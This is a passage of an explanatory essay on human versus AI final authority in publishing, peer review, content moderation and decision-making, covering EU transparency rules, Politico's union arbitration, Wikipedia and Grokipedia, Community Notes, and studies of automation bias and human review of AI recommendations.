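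None of these objections is strong when an AI decides small disputes from documents, both sides have given informed consent, and either side can afford to appeal to a person. If the dispute is over a $600 deposit, those who would make the tenant wait for a human should probably have to justify the wait. In cases about a prison sentence or the custody of a child, the parties haven't consented and the facts depend on whom the judge believes, so better scores on simulated appeals would not be enough to justify letting an AI decide.

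## Who has the last word on AI-assisted publications?

Publishers face much the same question as the Quebec court, but they have to answer it before anyone complains. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This gives publishers a reason to leave the last word to a person, but they may still publish unchecked AI text if they label it.

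### What counts as review under the EU rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026, C(2026) 5054) define public interest broadly. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, as well as a lifestyle website's AI-edited comparison of diets for a disease. It doesn't cover a fantasy novel or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who requested it can see. The health body's screening guideline clearly qualifies, because it concerns public health and anyone can read it.

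The European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which includes, at a minimum, checking the facts. Editorial control is the power, exercised in practice, to approve, change or reject the substance of a text. Correcting the spelling does not count as either, and neither does having another AI check the draft, merely having an editorial policy, or approving the text without engaging with what it says.

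A cursory approval is rightly not enough for the exemption. Labels are there to warn readers that they may need to be careful, and the exemption is based on the assumption that somebody has already been careful for them. If an editor clicks "approve" after reading two paragraphs, readers get neither the warning nor a careful review.

The director who signed an 80-page guideline an hour before the deadline would not have reviewed it in this sense. The health body could still publish it without a label if the panel had examined the evidence and the body accepted legal responsibility, since the reviewer and the responsible party can be different. The Commission is less demanding in one of its own examples, which exempts AI-generated safety warnings if a public official approves them and the agency takes responsibility. The Commission does not specify what the official must check. The ban on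 cursory approval presumably applies there too, although an official may have only a minute to review a flood warning.

The exemption also depends on when the review happens. Suppose the health body produces a leaflet like this:

1. An AI drafts the leaflet.
2. A doctor checks every claim against the guideline.
3. An editor approves the text.
4. A web team asks the AI to shorten it for phones.

The doctor never saw the shortened version that patients will read. The AI may have cut the words "in women over 50", which changes the medical claim. The Commission therefore treats text as AI-generated if an AI modifies, supplements or reformulates it after sign-off, and any substantive change of this kind cancels the exemption. The health body must have someone review the shorter version or label it.

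Correcting a comma is presumably not a substantive change, but changing one word can be, as when "may prevent" becomes "prevents". The rule is awkward for publishers whose software writes headlines, summaries or translations after an editor has finished. They need to attach each approval to a specific version of the text, and send the text back to the editor if the AI changes it.

A publisher that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

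### The Code of Practice

Publishers can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Under its Commitment 4, media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as the health body, must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must identify whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures needed for adequate review. Signatories must also publish contact details for the responsible person, role or organisation.

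Publishers don't have to record individual reviews. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, also notes that the final Code drops an earlier requirement to classify content as either fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. Not having to log each review saves a local newspaper a good deal of paperwork and may protect journalists, because a detailed log could reveal a confidential source.

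But it makes the exemption hard to enforce. The Commission says an editorial policy alone doesn't prove review, yet a policy may be the only document a signatory has. An inspector could interview the editor or look at earlier versions of an article, but readers can't. *Who has to say it was AI?*, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, is studying how European newsrooms apply the rule, starting with Hungary, Romania and Germany. Its researchers point out that an article without a label may have a human author, fall outside the rule or qualify for the exemption, and nobody outside the newsroom can tell which, so they don't try to judge whether any outlet is complying.

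### An AI-written article without a label

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, criticises the result of the AI labelling rules. A newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person signs it off. Meanwhile, Anthropic adds an invisible watermark to Claude's output to comply with a separate duty on AI developers. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote a full draft or only corrected the grammar, and it is added in both cases. The law exempts standard editing help from marking, but a user who asks Claude to proofread an email may get the mark anyway.

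Stan's summary makes the exemption sound a little easier to get than it is, since the person has to examine the article, not just sign it. The criticism still applies when the review is thorough. In *AI-generated journalism*, written before the rule took effect, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) argued that checking an article's facts doesn't change who wrote it. They think readers are entitled to choose between human and AI authors, much as they choose between journalists. They would exempt a publisher from disclosure only if a journalist had transformed the text, not just paraphrased it. In their experiment with 227 Dutch participants, people wanted to know the source whether or not the topic was controversial.

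The exemption for checked text is a flaw if the label is meant to work as a byline, but it makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text. A practical argument favours treating the label as a warning. An editor may rewrite half of an AI draft, ask the AI to smooth the joins and then rewrite it again. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) concludes that newsrooms can't feasibly track which parts came from the AI when they edit repeatedly like this. They can still establish whether anyone reviewed the final version.

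Too many labels could also make readers ignore them. The European Broadcasting Union's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) raises a related objection, though to a broad definition of deepfakes and not about text. The European Federation of Journalists wants both human review of everything AI generates and a label. A newspaper can already offer both with a note such as "drafted by AI, checked by our health editor", which tells readers more than a bare label or no label.

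Few publishers seem to disclose AI use when the law doesn't require it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 online articles from 1,500 US newspapers. Detection software flagged about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 94% of the publishers didn't disclose any AI use. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as articles the software attributed to people. Detectors make mistakes, and newspapers that use AI may differ in other ways from those that don't. But if the figures are even roughly right, many editors didn't check the AI's text or didn't check it well.

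### Politico's union contract

Journalists at Politico, a US political news company, bargained for a stricter rule. Their first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that materially affect their jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards.

The dispute concerned two products. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other, Report-Builder, generated policy reports for paying subscribers. No journalist edited either. According to Talking Biz News, the union said that one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids, and that the company removed errors quietly instead of following its correction procedure. Report-Builder's output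 described *Roe v. Wade* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022.

Politico argued in its defence that Report-Builder didn't belong to the newsroom. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz agreed at the hearing that he would not publish some of the tool's output as articles. But he argued that editorial standards didn't apply, because product and engineering staff had built the tool and editorial staff didn't review what it wrote. On this reasoning, a company could escape a duty to review AI text by keeping it from editors. Subscribers would hardly notice the distinction, since the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists.

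The arbitrator ruled against Politico in November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had given no proper notice of either product and had provided no human oversight. He also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That remark was about two particular tools and would not count against a more accurate one, but Politico would have to give notice and provide oversight however accurate the tool was.

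Politico's management said it respected the decision (full statement in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). In the week the ruling became public, the NewsGuild, the journalists' national union, launched a campaign demanding, among other things, that journalists "have the final say in published work". According to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, Politico agreed after months of negotiation to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries.

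Under Article 50(4), Politico could probably have published the same summaries by labelling them as AI-generated, but a label would not have satisfied the union contract. The contract protects readers only indirectly, though, through employees who have jobs to defend as well as standards, and a newsroom without a union has no such rule.

### Why an AI can't be an author of a journal article

In early 2023, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, leading journals and publishing bodies ruled this out. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship:

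1. contributing substantially to the research
2. drafting the article or revising it critically
3. approving the final version
4. agreeing to be accountable for the work.

A language model can do much of what the first two conditions describe. It can also produce the word "approved", but it can't accept the consequences if the data turn out to be false. The committee therefore reserves authorship for people, who must take responsibility for any AI-assisted material and disclose how they used the AI. Unlike Article 50(4), this rule requires disclosure even when the authors have checked the text.

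The rule doesn't stop an AI from doing nearly all the work. A researcher could submit a paper after an AI had designed the study, analysed the data and written the text, and honestly accept responsibility for it while understanding only half of it. Journals have always had some authors who understand only part of their own paper. For example, a surgeon and a statistician who write a paper together may each rely on the other's expertise. If the surgeon relies on an AI instead, nobody on the author list can explain the statistics.

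### AI reviews at scientific conferences

Peer reviewers advise on whether to publish a paper, and editors or conference committees decide. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI in the advisory role at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

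The AI gave no scores and made no recommendations. AAAI told reviewers that people alone would decide which papers advanced to the second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could answer both the AI's and the human reviewers' criticisms before the committee made its final decisions.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, in which people rated their agreement with statements about a review from -2 to +2.

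| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| It identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It contained technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

The first three differences favour the AI and the last two favour people. Respondents chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Still, the pattern is plausible. An AI can check every equation in a paper without getting tired, but deciding whether a flawed equation ruins the paper or needs only a footnote requires a sense of what matters in the field. Respondents also wrote that the AI was poor at ranking problems by importance. This is a reasonable argument for having people decide the score, at least with the system AAAI used.

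Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. This may be an underestimate, since the analysts in the farming trial seldom mentioned the agent that had steered them. AAAI also planned to have AI summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, pointing out where they agreed and disagreed. A summary like that could influence a decision more than another review, because a busy committee member might read it in place of the discussion.

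Other conferences have focused on how human reviewers use AI. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, some reviewers agreed not to use language models at all. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 of them broke this agreement in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked each suspected case. Many reviewers were required to review because they had submitted their own papers, and ICML rejected 497 submissions as a penalty.

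This is an unusually clear example of holding people accountable for how they use AI, but it is harsh because a rejected paper may have co-authors who did nothing wrong. Reliable enforcement is also difficult, since ordinary detection software can mistake a person's AI-assisted review for one written entirely by AI. ICML used a different method instead.

QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a 2027 conference on quantum information, lets reviewers use AI but requires them to disclose how they used it. They must evaluate each paper themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on and take responsibility for every claim and score. This rule seems easier to follow because honest reviewers have no reason to hide their use of AI. But it relies on reviewers to read the papers themselves, and a committee can't easily tell whether they did.

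### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia's articles, and no editor-in-chief approves them. Each language edition makes its own rules. In March 2026, editors of the English edition prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and, subject to checks, to help translate articles from other editions. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's work, such as references to books that don't exist.

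Wikipedia's rule is stricter than Article 50(4), because even a careful review doesn't make an AI-written article acceptable, so Wikipedia turns away some good text. The editors' main argument is that an AI can produce a plausible article in a minute, while a volunteer may need an afternoon to discover that its sources don't support it.

People also settle disputes, for example if two editors disagree about whether Wikipedia's article on breast screening should begin with "one death fewer per 1,000 women" or "20% fewer deaths".

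1. They discuss it on the article's talk page, where other editors may hide comments that an AI has obviously written.
2. If they remain stuck, they can ask an uninvolved editor for an opinion or take the dispute to a noticeboard.
3. Either of them can open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to join in and usually runs for about a month.
4. An uninvolved editor can then close the discussion by judging which side has the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies, and doesn't simply count votes.

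An elected Arbitration Committee can ban people who behave badly, but it normally doesn't rule on what an article should say. Editors can reopen the question when new evidence or better arguments appear, so no person or body has permanent authority over the sentence about deaths. The process is slow and favours people with time to spare, but readers can see who argued for what, and editors who lose can find out why.

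On Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles, the company's AI model, Grok, produces the articles. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. If a reader proposed "one death fewer per 1,000 women", Grok could decide within minutes instead of a month. It could also check a correction against dozens of sources, which few volunteers would do for an obscure article.

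This may be the better system for fixing a wrong date or a broken link. But in the sentence about deaths, both figures are correct and the dispute is over emphasis. Grok would be judging a complaint about its own choice, using the same priorities that led to it. If it refused, the reader could suggest the edit again but would have no independent community to ask. The system concentrates authority in one model, which writes the articles, reviews edits and settles disputes, and xAI can change that model's priorities for every article at once.

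### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers can propose a Community Note that corrects or adds context to a misleading post. AI programs have also been able to write notes since a pilot began in 2025. An AI can't get its own note displayed, because that depends on ratings from human contributors.

A simple majority of raters doesn't decide, since one political camp could then outvote another. X looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In its basic published model, the expected rating that user *u* gives note *n* is

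*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating across the whole system, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the user tends to be. *f*ᵤ is the user's position on a spectrum of opinion that the software infers from past ratings, and *f*ₙ is the note's position. Their product accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain. Broadly, X displays a note when *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

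This example simplifies the calculation and uses invented numbers. Suppose that *μ* is 0.2, all users are equally generous, and raters belong to two camps, one with *f*ᵤ equal to +1 and the other with *f*ᵤ equal to -1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful.

| Note | Average rating from the +1 camp | Average rating from the -1 camp | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
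| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | Yes |

Note A would stay hidden even if nine-tenths of its raters came from the first camp and its approval reached 90%. Note B has only 80% approval but appeals to both camps.

Having AI write the notes and people rate them is a sensible way to divide the work. Writing a good note requires finding sources quickly, which AI does well, while the ratings come from people with different values. Drafting is no longer a bottleneck, but rating may become one. If AI programs wrote 50 notes for every one that people write now, raters would have to skim them or leave most unrated. An AI that learned from past ratings might also become better at sounding fair to both sides than at being correct.

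Agreement between opponents is also an imperfect test of truth, as with the Habermas Machine's group statements. An accurate note on a divisive subject may never get enough support from both camps, which leaves the misleading post uncorrected. By choosing the formula and the threshold, X made a value judgement about how often to risk showing no note in order to avoid showing a biased one. It did at least publish the rule, so outsiders can criticise it.

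### Complaints about removed posts

Social media platforms also decide what stays published. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform removes or restricts can generally complain to the platform for free for at least six months afterwards. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule applies only to complaints, so software can still remove a post without anyone looking at it.

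Platforms must send the EU a statement of reasons for most moderation decisions. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, found 153 million statements in the synthetic media category between September 2023 and April 2026. In about 98% of them, platforms acted without a notice from a user or an outside body. They reported removing content about 130 million times and labelling it only 1.4 million times. The statements don't show that platforms acted because the content was synthetic, and platforms may label many posts without reporting the labels.

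That is about 160,000 statements a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the platforms would need nearly 3,400 people working eight-hour days for this category alone. If people reviewed only the decisions that users challenged, and users challenged one in a hundred, 34 people could do the work.

It also leaves many mistakes uncorrected, because people who don't know their rights, or don't think a joke is worth defending, won't complain. Such mistakes may be common. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a label despite containing only benign information. Platforms could catch more errors by having staff check a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

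The word "solely" allows an AI to recommend an answer to each complaint and an employee to confirm it. How much that employee must do is a problem throughout the law, and "supervision" could mean less than reading every complaint. But users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform, or to a court for a binding decision.

These institutions put people at different points in the process:

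| Institution or rule | Who drafts | Who reviews | Who settles disputes | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4), text without a label | People or AI | A person with relevant knowledge, or an editor | The publisher, then regulators and courts | Whoever holds editorial responsibility |
| Politico's union contract | Journalists, or AI under human oversight | Newsroom staff | An arbitrator, if the union says the company broke the contract | Politico |
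| Medical journals | Human authors, who may use AI if they disclose it | Peer reviewers | The journal's editors | The human authors |
| AAAI-26 | Authors write the papers; people and an AI write the reviews | Senior committee members and area chairs | The same committee members and chairs | Authors for their papers, the committee for its decisions |
| English Wikipedia | Volunteers, with AI for limited tasks | Other volunteers | Open discussion, which an uninvolved editor may close | The volunteer who made the edit, though anyone can correct it |
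| Grokipedia | Grok | Grok, after readers' suggestions | Grok | xAI, with no named editor |
| Community Notes | People or AI | Human raters | A published formula applied to their ratings | No one signs a note; further ratings can remove it |
| Article 20(6), complaints about moderation | Users write the posts; staff or software make the first decision | The platform's staff, who may use AI | The platform, then an outside body or a court | The platform |

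## Does a human final say improve decisions?

Many of these institutions have a person review the AI's answers, partly hoping to catch its mistakes. But a reviewer can also overturn correct answers. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often each happens, which researchers have studied among doctors, judges and recruiters.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to decide whether claims meet fixed rules, and a clerk checks every decision. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clerk catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the clerk wrongly overturns. The errors that remain are the ones the clerk misses and the ones the clerk introduces, so the final error rate is

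*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Without the clerk it would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*,

which just means that the clerk corrects more decisions than they spoil.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the clerk catches 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 claims, the AI gets 50 wrong and the clerk corrects 20 of them. But the clerk also overturns 28 or 29 of the 950 correct decisions. The final error rate is 5.85%, so the office would have made fewer mistakes without the clerk. This happens even though the clerk is about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, because there are 19 times as many right answers.

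As the AI improves, the clerk has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil:

| AI's error rate | Correct answers for each wrong one | Highest *w* at which a clerk who catches 40% of errors still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

The table holds *c* at 40%, which is probably generous, because a better AI leaves subtler errors and people stop looking for mistakes they seldom find. But *w* may also fall as people learn to trust the system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was good, or they may have stopped checking. Patient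 mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring.

The formula also treats every error as equally bad. In the example, the clerk is still worth having if the errors they catch are on average more than about 1.4 times as bad as the ones they introduce. An office that considers wrongly refusing a disabled claimant much worse than wrongly paying someone might reasonably keep a clerk who adds errors overall.

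### Teams against the better of the two

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, involving people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

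Two tasks tested with the same experimental design illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why human review tends to fail on the hard tasks where people hope it will help.

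*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the researchers' update to their meta-analysis, doesn't show the losses fading. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35. The first analysis had given some reason to think the losses were fading, because it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

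The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is also harsh, because an experimenter can see afterwards whether the person or the AI scored higher, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. Part of the higher scorer's lead may also be luck. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction.

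### Radiologists who counted the evidence twice

Even diligent reviewers can go wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied what professional radiologists could see when they read a case. Some had an AI's predictions, and some had contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, 227 radiologists took part, and the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

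Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely if the patient has the disease, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The AI then flags the patient because of the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence of the same strength will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 64%.

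Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion about online fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction improved results only negligibly over dividing up the cases without it.

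A human final say may even make decisions worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI had low confidence and was wrong more often than right. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it where the AI was wrong. On those items, where an independent opinion would be most useful, people tended to adopt the AI's incorrect answers.

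### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Bail is a harder test because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this problem and applied them to US judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average across all the judges would not have revealed this group, and a ban on overrides would have prevented their better decisions. But a court would need a long record of each judge's decisions to identify them, and defendants might fairly object if only some judges could depart from the recommendation.

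Recommendations also influence judges who are free to ignore them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the algorithm is presumably easier to defend than one who didn't, so judges may be less free to overrule it than they seem.

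### Automation bias in doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the formula, it means a low *c*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was a simulation, and a tool that was wrong so often might not last long in a clinic, so these figures show how strong the bias can be but not its usual strength.

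Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

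Automation bias doesn't account for all of that gap, because the doctors given planted errors also got three fewer pieces of good advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice left anyone worse off than no advice.

How often people follow wrong advice also depends on how the AI presents it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three styles of advice from GPT-4. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses adopted the top one in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis in about 30%. Because *c* depends partly on how the advice is presented, a regulator can't assume a single value for all radiologists.

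Experience may protect some doctors from bad AI advice. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced physicians kept their accuracy when an AI gave a convincing rationale for wrong advice, while medical students deferred to it more. But even the most experienced readers lost a good deal of accuracy in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks were very different.

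Experience using the AI is less of a safeguard. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, and then judged the drug more effective for them. Because the physicians had acted on the classification, their own results seemed to confirm it.

### Putting real numbers into the formula

Few studies publish enough data to calculate both *c* and *w*. One exception is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Seeing the AI's answer led them to correct 110 mistakes and abandon 23 right answers.

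That is a large benefit compared with doctors alone, but a loss compared with the AI alone. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions it got right.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by contrast, reports a small pilot in which over half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The 34 participants, most of them nurses, accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. The last column of the table gives *w*/(*c* + *w*), the AI error rate above which reviewers like these would help.

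| Task | AI's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct answers overturned (*w*) | Error rate after review | Review helps if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% | 24% |
| Primary care cases | 52% | 50% | 16.5% | 34% | 25% |

The pilot's figures rest on the optimistic assumption that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to a right decision. Still, the two groups of reviewers have almost the same break-even point. Review helped in the pilot because the AI was very poor, and it hurt in dermatology because the AI was fairly good.

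The dermatology study also suggests that convincing citations can make reviewers worse at catching AI errors. When the doctor had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, doctors who thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which sources looked convincing, but the result matters because many people expect citations to make AI errors easier to catch.

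Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. But automation bias has few chances to do harm when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy with its help in just 32.

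Some doctors instead ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of an AI assistant in primary care clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92% of its outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in under 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions justified only 28% of the time. Busy clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the other 72%.

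Changing how people work with an AI can bring their performance closer to that of the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to a language model did worse than the model alone. In response, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on both. In their trial with 70 US doctors, those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

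So the doctors' final say may have reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, but it didn't improve it. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI went second, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to echo what the doctor had already written. A second opinion that echoes the first is worth less than it appears, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

### Do overseers correct discrimination?

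Lawmakers often hope that a person will stop an AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants were equally likely to follow either AI. In an early summary of the results, Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55% for both.

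If an AI recommends a man over a similarly qualified woman, the recommendation may look reasonable, because only one person can get the job. The bias is visible only across hundreds of decisions, so a recruiter who reviews them one at a time can't see it. An overseer may also share the AI's bias, in which case the AI's advice will seem right.

Changing the AI had more effect than adding the overseer. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not bias by nationality. For this kind of error, having an auditor examine a thousand recommendations together would probably be more useful than having a different person approve each one.

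### When people add value

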